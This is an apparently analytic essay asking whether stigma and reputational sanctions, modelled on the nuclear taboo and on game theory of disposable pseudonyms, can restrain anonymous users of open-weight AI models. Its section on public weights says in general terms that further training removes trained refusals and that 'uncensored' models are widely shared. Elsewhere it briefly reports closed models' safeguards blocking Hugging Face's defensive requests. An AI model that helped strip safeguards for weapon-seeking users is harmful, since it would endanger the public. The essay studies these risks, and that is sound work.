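# Why stigma needs identifiable actors: reputation and anonymous users of AI models

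## Open models, unseen users and the question the nuclear taboo raises

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their identities are widely known: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which presents its latest yearbook, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026. Israel does not publicly acknowledge its weapons, and the United Kingdom and France have decided to stop publishing the size of their stockpiles. Even so, SIPRI's researchers can estimate North Korea's arsenal (around 60 warheads) and report on building work at Israel's nuclear research centre.

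No comparable list exists for artificial intelligence. Many AI models are now open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, alter and run them on their own hardware, and nobody counts the people who do. The closest thing to a count is the number of downloads. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million a month for a single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. One person can download a model many times and pass copies to others, so nobody can work out from this figure how many people use the model or who they are.

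Several scholars of international relations hold that states have kept from using nuclear weapons partly because using them would be a disgrace. But people can only disgrace an actor they can identify. A government that used a nuclear weapon would be shamed for generations, while nobody could shame a person who asked an AI model on a laptop for help with a weapon and told no one. The nuclear comparison therefore raises the question of whether stigma can restrain that person.

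### Taboo, stigma, reputation, conscience

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the shared belief that such use is wrong, not just the record of non-use. It does not stop nuclear-armed states from owning the weapons or openly preparing to use them. A separate campaign seeks to ban possession too. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries have joined or are joining the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from its first review conference, so it is publicly known which of them were absent.

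Three further terms have distinct meanings. Stigma is a shared judgement that an act and anyone who commits it are disgraceful. A reputational sanction is a loss of standing, trust or dealings that others impose on someone for what they know that person did. An internalised norm is a rule that a person follows because breaking it would feel wrong, even if nobody found out.

Stigma, reputational sanctions and internalised norms usually occur together, but they need not. A village may despise whoever poisoned its well without ever finding out who it was, so there is stigma but no sanction. A bank may refuse a loan to a man who went bankrupt through bad luck, though nobody thinks him disgraceful. This is a reputational sanction without stigma. Someone who lives among meat-eaters may refuse meat for life, even when eating alone, because of an internalised norm that the neighbours do not share.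 Of the three, only the sanction requires other people to know who did the act.

The nuclear taboo, as Tannenwald describes it, involves both how other people would react and how leaders themselves think. She lists among its features an expectation of "awful or uncertain consequences or sanctions if violated". She also writes that the taboo has become more unthinking over time, so that leaders take it for granted, and this would presumably still hold if no one else could find out what a leader did.

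### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it responds to a user. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, explains that they hold what the model learned in training. Whoever has the weights therefore has the model. The company behind a closed model such as ChatGPT or Claude keeps the weights private, and people use the model through a service the company controls. The company can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse, close accounts, correct faults or withdraw the model.

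Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b. It could stop offering the download, which would make the model harder to find, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

OpenAI also cannot see those copies in use. An open-weight model can run without an internet connection. Developers then have no way to monitor what people ask, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report.

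The use of open models is not always unseen, though, because the largest ones need far more hardware than people have at home. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade-press article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as too big to run locally in practice. People who want to use it will normally go through a company that runs it on its own servers and can see their requests. (Some providers offer to retain no data, which *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions as a way to keep test questions private.) Private local users, who run models on their own machines where no company sees the requests, mostly use smaller models.

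Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filters off. The trained refusals are in the weights, so a person who can change the weights can remove them. According to Casper and colleagues, enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious. An open-weight model altered to stop refusing harmful requests is called an uncensored model, and thousands of them are available for download.

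Removing a model's refusals makes it willing to answer, but it still has only the knowledge it acquired in training, and its answers may be wrong or unhelpful. Some developers therefore try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and one on gpt-oss in which it did not work.

### How far behind the open models are

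How much a private user could get from an open model depends partly on how good open models are. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent day on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the trials in which the researchers resampled the scores. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months.

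Using a different index, the more recent *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures go out of date quickly because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

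These figures probably understate the true gap. Epoch AI gives two reasons: open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed companies do not always release their strongest models. The LessWrong post estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside companies serving open models may degrade them, which would exaggerate the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a forecast that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to about nine months as chip controls tighten and closed developers make it harder to learn from their models' outputs.

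The lag also varies by subject and hardware. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, reports that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. An August 2025 finding on the same list is that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Although older, the second finding is the relevant one for private local users.

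These indexes suggest that a person with a good home computer can probably run a model about as capable, on general tests, as the best closed models of a year ago, and can do so with nobody watching. The indexes don't measure how much a model can help someone with a weapon, and we shouldn't infer that from them.

### Three acts and their witnesses

Altering a model, publishing the altered version and privately asking it for help with a weapon are separate acts, often done by different people, and they differ greatly in who sees them. Public discussion of uncensored models tends to treat these acts as one activity. After a demonstration for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that such software was available on "kind of the black market" and that people could use it to "build weapons of mass destruction", Michigan Public reported, though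 thousands of these models are listed on a public website.

People can alter a model entirely on their own computers without anyone else finding out. They can also have legitimate reasons for doing so. Michigan Public's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks as uses for models without refusals. Refusals can also hinder defenders, including Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the models in question. According to @IT, when Hugging Face came under cyberattack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then defended itself with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A stigma on removing refusals, regardless of purpose, would affect people like these.

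Fine-tuners, the people who alter open-weight models, matter most here when they publish the result. The host, the company whose site stores models for others to download, can see the upload and the account it came from. Other users, researchers, journalists and the police can see the listing too. Often another account, a redistributor, then repackages the altered model so that it runs on ordinary computers. By the time a model reaches its user, it may have passed through several people in several countries, and Casper and colleagues observe that such chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. People can therefore see that an altered model was published and still disagree about who should bear the stigma.

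When a model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else sees a private request for help with a weapon. Outsiders mostly learn of such requests because users talk about them. Michigan Public reports that the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The participant may have invented the claim. People who boast in chat rooms are also a poor sample of people who ask, and outsiders cannot count the discreet ones. Police who seize a computer may find a record of requests on it, but by then they already have a suspect.

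The nuclear taboo is an awkward precedent for a stigma against asking an AI model how to make a weapon. The taboo applies to using nuclear weapons, but asking how to make a weapon is preparation, which nuclear-armed states do openly when they budget for their arsenals and display them in military parades. A stigma strong enough to prevent such questions would have to apply at this earlier stage.

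### Names, handles and no name at all

An act can be sanctioned only if somebody sees it and connects it to a person. Attribution means establishing who committed an act, and it does not require a legal name. A pseudonymous actor uses a lasting name that is not tied to a legal identity, while an anonymous actor has no lasting name, so nobody can link one of their acts to the next.

A fine-tuner who has posted models under the same handle for two years is pseudonymous. The handle may have followers and a record, and its owner could lose both without anyone learning their real name. Someone who opens an account, uploads one model and never comes back is anonymous for most purposes. Someone who runs a model privately on their own computer is anonymous by default. The same person can be pseudonymous and anonymous in one evening, if they publish a model under a well-known handle and then privately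 ask it questions that their followers will never know about.

The claim to be tested is that stigma restrains only people whom others can identify. People whom nobody can identify, by legal name or by handle, cannot lose standing, trust or dealings, so even harsh judgement has no consequences for them. The nuclear case seems to fit. Tannenwald argues that treaties and other agreements have multiplied the forums in which a government would have to defend a decision to use nuclear weapons, and that this raises the burden of proof for any such decision. Someone who runs an open model privately on their own computer does not have to defend how they use it in any comparable forum.

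Stigma may need identifiable actors when it works through reputation, but not when it works through conscience. Tannenwald draws on the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink, who distinguish three processes by which norms take hold: bargaining and adaptation under pressure, moral persuasion, and the gradual influence of institutions and habit. Pressure requires an identifiable target, but persuasion and habit can also reach people who will never be identified, and someone who has come to find mass killing vile still finds it vile when nobody is watching.

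How much moral restraint helps depends on how many people lack it. Suppose 3 million people had a model that could really help with a weapon, and all but one in a million were too decent to ask. That would leave three people who might ask, and nobody would know who they were.

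## Why nuclear-armed states could be held to a norm

Nuclear weapons carried little stigma in 1945. Tannenwald writes that in polls shortly after the war, about 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the only protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. A decade later, senior American officials still expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

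No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Scholars disagree about why, and the disagreement matters for AI because only some of the reasons they propose would also restrain a person nobody could identify.

### How the taboo grew against American wishes

The Franck report, a June 1945 appeal by scientists for alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan, expressed the hope that armies might refrain from using nuclear weapons, as they had refrained from using poison gas in the Second World War after using it in the First. Tannenwald describes how American officials began to worry about this comparison once reports of deaths from radiation arrived from Japan. President Franklin Roosevelt had publicly condemned gas as inhumane in 1943, and officials did not want the new weapon put in the same class. The War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built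 the bomb, made a sustained effort to play down the evidence, which suggests that the government cared about its reputation.

President Harry Truman treated the atomic bomb as different from other weapons. In 1946 he gave custody of it to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and reserved the decision to use it for the president. That year, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly asked for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined a category of "weapons of mass destruction" that included atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons. Tannenwald regards this kind of classification as a first step in stigmatising anything, since people have to see an object as different from similar ones before they can single it out.

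Cold War rivalry helped to establish the norm. The Soviet Union regularly proposed a ban on using nuclear weapons while building its own. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started a "ban the bomb" petition, which 500 million people quickly signed. Tannenwald treats the petition as partly a Soviet attempt to discredit American weapons, but it plainly appealed to many people who had no interest in that aim. Both superpowers felt obliged to join disarmament talks to protect their moral standing. Even if they did so cynically, they helped to spread the idea that something was wrong with the weapons they were building.

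The American government resisted this idea for years. Eisenhower's administration promoted a competing norm that would have allowed selective use, and the nuclear powers consistently voted against UN resolutions declaring nuclear use illegal. Tannenwald concludes that the interests of powerful states alone cannot explain the taboo, because protest movements and states without nuclear weapons did so much to create it. The strategic stalemate between the superpowers also contributed, but only from the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

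She distinguishes four routes by which the taboo developed. Two of them, pressure from social movements and rivalry between states, need a government that someone can accuse. The third is the restraint of individual leaders, who may act from conscience or because they think the weapons have little military use. The fourth is repetition. As years pass without nuclear use, for whatever reason, people come to see non-use as an obligation. Repetition can work without accusations, but it needs a public record, such as the one showing that no one has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nobody could know how many owners of an open-weight model have refrained from asking it for help with a weapon.

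### World opinion and private horror

The best evidence for the taboo comes from wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, where fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for US restraint. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) summarises Tannenwald's 1999 account of the Korean War, in which many people in Eisenhower's administration believed that atomic weapons could halt the Chinese counteroffensive, but Eisenhower decided against them because of how the public would respond at home and abroad. One official granted that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve the same military results, but warned that "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different".

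Korea is an imperfect test because the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, so Eisenhower could not rule out retaliation altogether. But Tannenwald also counted public opposition among the main constraints on American nuclear use in the conflict with North Vietnam, as Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) note in *Atomic responsiveness*. Goddard and Larkin cite the scholar Lynn Eden, who found that officials argued throughout the Korean and Vietnam wars over whether they could and should use nuclear weapons, and that such arguments were not entirely absent in the 1991 Gulf War. Officials would not have argued over an option they found unthinkable, so at least in Korea and Vietnam they seem to have considered it and rejected it because of the consequences they expected.

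Concern for world opinion is concern for reputation, so Truman's conduct in August 1945 is better evidence of conscience. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, after receiving reports and photographs of the damage, he ordered a halt to further atomic attacks. According to Tannenwald, he told his cabinet that the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible". Most Americans approved of the bombings, so he had little reason to fear blame for a third. But his horror came only after the second bomb, which is a reason not to rely on conscience alone.

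The political scientist T. V. Paul, who prefers the term "tradition of non-use", gives reputation a larger role than Tannenwald does. As Smetana and colleagues summarise his argument, leaders hold back out of concern for their reputation, partly because they expect the public to disapprove, and their repeated restraint becomes a practice. Leaders can keep up this tradition without finding nuclear weapons abhorrent, as long as they expect that breaking it would badly damage their reputation. If Paul is right, a leader who could use a nuclear weapon without anyone finding out would have much less reason not to.

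The two accounts overlap. Tannenwald gives public reaction a large role, and Goddard and Larkin point out that leaders may respect the bright line against nuclear use to protect their reputations as well as on principle. They cite Reid Pauly's study of Cold War wargames, in which officials and other elite players worried about gaining a "warmongering" reputation.

### Which reasons would survive anonymity

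Deterrence theorists argue that leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons because the other side, or its nuclear-armed patron, might strike back. This explanation doesn't depend on shame or conscience. Goddard and Larkin complain that recent research treats it as a single explanation when it contains two. The first is the damage that retaliation would do, and the second is credibility, meaning how far the enemy believes that retaliation would come. A threat can have one without the other. In the 1950s Eisenhower's administration threatened aggressors with massive retaliation, which would have done enormous damage, but critics doubted that any president would carry out a threat that might amount to suicide. A fully believable threat will also fail if the enemy can bear the damage.

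Goddard and Larkin also split the moral explanation into two beliefs. Someone may believe that nuclear weapons are illegitimate in themselves, which is the taboo proper, or only that killing civilians on a large scale is wrong. These beliefs can lead to different judgments about small, accurate nuclear weapons. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos with Minuteman III missiles would kill 3 to 4 million people, and that precision weapons might reduce the number to as few as 700. A leader who objected only to mass civilian deaths might accept the attack with precision weapons, while one who held to the taboo would reject both.

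A simpler explanation is that nuclear weapons are often not very useful. If conventional bombs can destroy the target, a leader doesn't need nuclear ones. Leaders may also fear setting a precedent that an enemy will follow later.

The table shows which of these reasons would still restrain a government that could explode a nuclear weapon without being identified.

| Reason for restraint | What the leader thinks | Would it survive anonymity? |
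|---|---|---|
| Cost and credibility of retaliation | "They would strike back, and we could not bear it" | No, because nobody knows whom to strike |
| Reputation | "We would be outcasts" | No, because nobody knows whom to condemn |
| Precedent | "Next time someone will do it to us" | Largely |
| Low military utility | "Other weapons would do the job" | Yes |
| Conviction | "It would be wrong" | Yes |

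Even if a nuclear attacker remained unknown, the fear of setting a precedent would largely persist, because the explosion would be public and other governments would see that someone had broken the tradition and got away with it. But an act that stays wholly secret sets no precedent, so this fear would do little to restrain someone who privately asks an AI model for help with a weapon.

The historical record cannot show how much each reason contributed, because a president who thinks nuclear use is wrong and one who dreads being condemned for it will behave the same way as long as others can see what they do. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they change one consideration at a time and see whether people's answers change.

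### What the public would approve

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) reported one of the first of these experiments in *Atomic Aversion*. They asked Americans about a hypothetical strike on al-Qaeda, varying whether nuclear weapons had an advantage over conventional ones. They found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and support for it rose dramatically when nuclear weapons were better at destroying the target. Most opponents seemed to fear setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reason is self-interested, but it would still largely apply if the state using the weapons were anonymous.

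Sagan and Valentino followed this in 2017 with an experiment about a hypothetical war against Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a densely populated city would spare the United States a costly ground invasion. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version and two million in another. Smetana and colleagues report that more than half of the American respondents preferred the strike and almost 60% would have approved of it. In similar experiments, Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found that British, French and Israeli respondents would also support nuclear use when it was more effective, though they preferred conventional weapons, all else being equal, and their support fell as civilian deaths rose. Schwartz (2024), in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, concludes from survey research that publics would back nuclear use in many circumstances, and that governments need stronger checks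 on the decision.

Other researchers lowered support by changing what respondents had in mind. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded people of the legal and ethical rules against targeting civilians, fewer supported bombing the Iranian city. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells also reduced support by vividly describing what a nuclear blast does. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the support for nuclear strikes to quirks of human judgement. Several of these raised support in their experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, including psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less as the number of victims grows. Approval in a survey may therefore partly reflect a failure to picture the dead. But a conviction that people act on only after a reminder offers little protection when nobody reminds them.

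*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), a newer experiment, gives more evidence for the taboo. It presented 1,046 American adults with military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian casualties, chance of success and type of weapon, so that the effect of each could be estimated separately. Casualties mattered most, but respondents also preferred some weapons to others when casualties and effectiveness were the same. They liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often chose a weapon they disliked less even when another would have worked better or killed fewer people. Weighing consequences cannot explain that choice, and the low ranking of chemical and biological weapons suggests that people find those weapons repugnant in themselves too.

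Most Russians surveyed by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco also opposed using nuclear weapons in the scenarios they were given. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 64% opposed a nuclear explosion meant only as a demonstration, in an unpopulated area. They could hardly have been objecting to civilian deaths, though they may have feared escalation. About 71% opposed a strike on a military target in Ukraine.

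### What officials would advise

Surveys of the public provide evidence about whether ordinary people are convinced nuclear use is wrong. They can't show what a president or prime minister would do, because the public doesn't make the decision and people in government may think differently. Earlier studies of officials and other elites found a strong aversion to nuclear use, even where it promised major military advantages. Researchers could only guess at the link between the two groups until Smetana and colleagues tested it directly.

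They recruited 103 members of the UK parliament, 420 US government employees and 406 UK government employees, and asked them to imagine being national security adviser to their country's leader. In one scenario, Iran has attacked the country's troops with chemical weapons, killing at least 4,700 of them and 6,100 local civilians. The leader is choosing between a nuclear strike and a conventional one that would do less collateral damage but be less certain to destroy Iran's chemical stockpile. Some participants then read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, while others read that 81% opposed it.

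Among the American employees, 34% said they were likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it, and 57% when the public supported it. The figure rose from 26% to 42% among British employees and from 19% to 35% among parliamentarians, although with so few parliamentarians the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Public opinion mattered less in a second scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, and its effect was statistically significant only among the British employees.

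These results fit Paul's emphasis on reputation, since many participants' advice depended on what an audience would think. But an audience can also encourage nuclear use. Reputation restrains leaders only when the people they care about disapprove, and in the surveys those people often did not. Public opinion also doesn't explain all of the advice, since about a third of the American employees would probably have recommended nuclear weapons against the wishes of four-fifths of the public. The participants were responding to an imaginary scenario, and many came from an online survey platform rather than the small circle that would advise a president in a crisis. The experiment is good evidence that officials listen to the public, but weaker evidence of how often they would choose to use nuclear weapons.

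### What put states within reach

Several features of nuclear weapons and the states that have them allowed the pressure to reach governments, whether it worked mainly through reputation or conscience.

Few states have ever had nuclear weapons, so campaigners, allies and rivals could direct their efforts at a handful of capitals. In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. One person's conscience also has more effect when so few people make the decision. In August 1945, Truman's horror was enough to stop the atomic bombing of Japan.

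Nuclear use is also unmistakable. Tannenwald calls the taboo a "bright line" norm, because once someone has crossed from non-use to use, everyone is in a new world. She adds that people had to draw the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, and then defend it against the development of smaller bombs. Goddard and Larkin expect such arguments to continue, since governments can appeal to self-defence, or to the accuracy of newer weapons, to make nuclear use look legitimate. But everybody would still know that the explosion had happened.

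In the wars where American leaders considered using the bomb, everyone would have known who had dropped it. The United States would still have had to deal with the same allies, trading partners and enemies afterward. Nuclear powers have made promises to other states, including declarations that they will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that broke such a promise could expect others to trust it less in later negotiations.

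Finally, the people who decide have to answer to others. They face voters, parliaments and party colleagues, and they may care how history will remember them. This applies less to autocracies. The Arms Control Association, writing about the Russian surveys, asks whether leaders of a repressive state care what the public thinks. So some governments are harder to shame than others, even when everyone can name them. And none of the nine nuclear-armed states has accepted the ban on possession, although all of them are identifiable.

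### The anonymous nuclear attack

A state that wanted to escape both retaliation and disgrace might try to hide its part in a nuclear attack by giving a weapon to terrorists. American advocates of invading Iraq in 2003 used this fear as a central argument. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, accept that a state could destroy an enemy and avoid retaliation if it could attack anonymously, but they dispute that it could stay anonymous.

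Lieber and Press examined a decade of terrorist incidents and found that investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. In a Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, they explain that governments put more effort into finding those responsible when an attack kills more people, and that a nuclear attack would set off an unprecedented search. They expect intercepted phone calls, informants, routine police work and tips from allies to matter more than laboratory analysis of the bomb's material.

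The second step is to trace the terrorist group to the government that sponsors it. Few states sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, by Lieber and Press's count, Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also want to give a nuclear weapon to a group it knew and trusted, which would narrow the search further. Pakistan would not entrust its future to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not entrust its future to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan.

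The impressive attribution rates cover only the first step, identifying the terrorist group, and they come from conventional attacks. The claim that investigators would also find the state behind a nuclear attack rests on reasoning from a short list of suspects. Worldwide, more than a quarter of high-casualty attacks went untraced, which suggests that attribution depends on how much the victims' government can spend on it. Deterrence also depends on whether leaders believe they could hide their role. Lieber and Press criticise American officials for publicly lamenting the limits of nuclear forensics, because a hostile government might conclude that it could get away with an attack.

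Their argument supports the claim that restraint through reputation or retaliation needs an identifiable actor. They argue that a government could not stay anonymous, not that it would hold back out of decency if it could. Their reasons carry over poorly to someone who asks an AI model for help with a weapon. Investigators traced those attacks because many people had died, whereas a request by itself kills nobody and starts no search. Investigators also couldn't begin with a list of one or two suspects. If the person went on to attack, the odds of identification might be high, but that threat would do more to deter the attack than the request.

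Lieber and Press's conclusion also concerns governments, which have territory, a population and their hold on power to lose. A terrorist group may have none of these, and it may want the world to know what it did. It may care about its standing among supporters, but they might admire the attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes this reservation in its title. Even if no government ever hands over a weapon, a group might steal one or obtain the material to build it. Identifying such a group would help governments punish it, but the prospect of disgrace would give it little reason to stop, so governments also try to keep nuclear material out of its hands.

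## What a reputational sanction requires

A reputational sanction depends on more than identification, as the case of terrorist groups suggests. Somebody has to see the act and connect it to a name, the actor has to value the reputation attached to that name, and the people who find out have to disapprove.

### A condition for deterrence

We can write these requirements as an inequality. It is a simplification, because it leaves out the law, retaliation and conscience, but it helps to show which requirement fails in a given case. A reputational sanction deters someone from an act when

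o × a × L > b

Here o is the chance that somebody sees the act, and a is the chance that whoever sees it can tie it to a name. L is the standing the named person would then lose, and b is the benefit they expect from the act, in the same units as L. Both chances are as estimated by the person considering the act, so a sanction won't deter someone who wrongly believes that nobody will notice.

Someone who has damaged the reputation of an online handle can open another account, and will do so if a new name is worth more than the damaged one. If opening the account takes no money or effort, L cannot exceed the value of the old name before the damage minus the value of a new one.

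The table applies the condition to four actors who would each gain 10 from the act (b = 10). The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between the rows matters.

| Actor | o | a | Value of name | Value of a new name | L | o × a × L | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State considering a nuclear strike | 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | No new name possible | 1,000 | 900 | Yes |
| Established handle, publishing a model | 0.9 | 1 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 40.5 | Yes |
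| New handle, publishing a model | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Private user, acting alone at home | 0 | – | 1,000 | No new name possible | 1,000 | 0 | No |

The new handle and the private user both escape the sanction. Everyone can see what the new handle's owner has done, but the owner loses nothing by abandoning the name. The private user has as much to lose as the state, but nobody sees the act. If discovery always led to the user's name, any chance of discovery above 1% would be enough to deter them, since 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 is 10. But someone who badly wants to kill a lot of people may put the benefit far above 10, and then even the state's 900 might not deter them.

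L can also be negative, because the handle's owner gains standing if the people whose opinion they care about admire the act. With L at −20, the left-hand side for the established handle is −18, so reputation becomes a second reason to go ahead. Making the act more visible or easier to attribute would then encourage it.

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Bénabou and Tirole multiply a person's gain or loss in reputation by a factor for the visibility of the act. This factor covers the chance that others will observe the act, how many will hear about it and how long the record will last. When the factor is zero, reputation does not affect the calculation, but the value the person puts on doing good still counts because it is a separate term.

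The inequality treats o, a and L as independent, but they are not. Fluet and Mungan (2020), in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions*, argue that when punishment becomes less likely, it also does less damage to the reputations of those who receive it. If the courts convict few offenders, many people with clean records are guilty too, so a conviction does less to distinguish the convicted from everyone else. A lower chance of being caught therefore weakens deterrence both directly and by reducing the reputational damage of a conviction. Fluet and Mungan offer this as one reason crime responds more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity.

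Rare acts are also hard to deter through reputation when people cannot observe them directly. *Laws and Norms with (Un)Observable Actions* (2020) analyses cases where people must rely on imperfect signs of an act. Norms then give weak incentives if the act is very rare or very common, because the signs barely change what anyone believes. Suppose one in a million users of a model asks it for help with a weapon, and some sign, such as an odd choice of downloads, marks everyone who asks but also 1% of those who don't. Only about one in 10,000 of the people with the sign would have asked. Almost everyone punished would be innocent if a community shunned all the people with the sign, but there would be no deterrent if it shunned none of them.

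### The price of disposable names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much cooperation a community can sustain when its members can change their names freely. The paper, written about the early web, describes a woman who won sympathy in an online support group by claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered that she was lying, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last reported to be telling people that she was dying of AIDS.

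Their analysis uses a game that strangers play in pairs, with a new random partner each round. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points for each combination, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the partner does. Two players who think only of the present round will therefore both defect and get nothing, although they could have had a point each by cooperating. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of self-interest leaving everyone worse off.

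At the end of each round, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. If α is 0.1, the average player stays for ten rounds. Players can look up the whole history of every name. Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average points per player per round, which is 1 if everybody always cooperates and 0 if everybody always defects. Each defection takes one point from the pair's total.

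When names are fixed, a simple rule produces full cooperation and an average payoff of 1 point. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and they defect against anyone who broke it. A player who breaks the rule gains one point now but loses two in the next round, when the new partner defects in punishment. The player has a 1 − α chance of still being in the game by then, so with α at 0.1 the expected loss is 1.8 points. If players occasionally defect by mistake, the average falls only slightly, because the player who slipped is the one punished and the punishment lasts one round.

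This rule fails once players can change their names. A player can defect, gain the extra point and come back under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with the supposed newcomer. A new name is as good as an old one, so L is zero.

One way to deter players who can change their names is to punish everybody. If all players agree to defect forever as soon as anyone defects, a new name gives no protection, and in theory the threat restores full cooperation. But a single malicious player or accidental defection then ends cooperation for good, and the average payoff drops to 0. Friedman and Resnick think somebody would probably bring down such a system for fun, and point to the people who spread computer viruses. A more forgiving version, in which everyone defects for a few rounds and then cooperates again, works in small groups if mistakes are very rare. In a large population, somebody makes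 a mistake in nearly every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop and players would have no reason to follow the rule.

A reputational sanction works if established players treat newcomers worse than they treat each other. Established players cooperate with each other, as do newcomers. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. A good record is then worth having because it protects a player from these defections, and anyone who discards a name has to face them again.

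The mistreatment has to be frequent enough to cancel the gain from defecting, which is one point. Suppose a player defects and comes back as a newcomer, and let q be the share of meetings with newcomers in which established players mistreat them. The player is still in the game with probability 1 − α. In a large population, the next partner is an established player with probability 1 − α, and the player loses two points if that partner mistreats them. With probability α the partner is another newcomer, and the player misses the extra point that an established player could have taken. The expected loss is (1 − α)(2 − α)q points. Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. When α = 0.1, established players must therefore mistreat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings with them, even if nobody makes mistakes.

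Defection against newcomers lowers the community's average payoff. In each round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are established players who have met a newcomer, which is 9% when α is 0.1. About 58% of those defect, or 5.3% of all players, and each defection destroys one point. The average payoff is therefore 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.947. A newcomer can expect to lose about one point in the first round and to recover half of it later by defecting against other newcomers. Faster turnover increases the community's loss. If a fifth of the players left each round, the average would be 0.889, and established players would defect in 69% of their meetings with newcomers.

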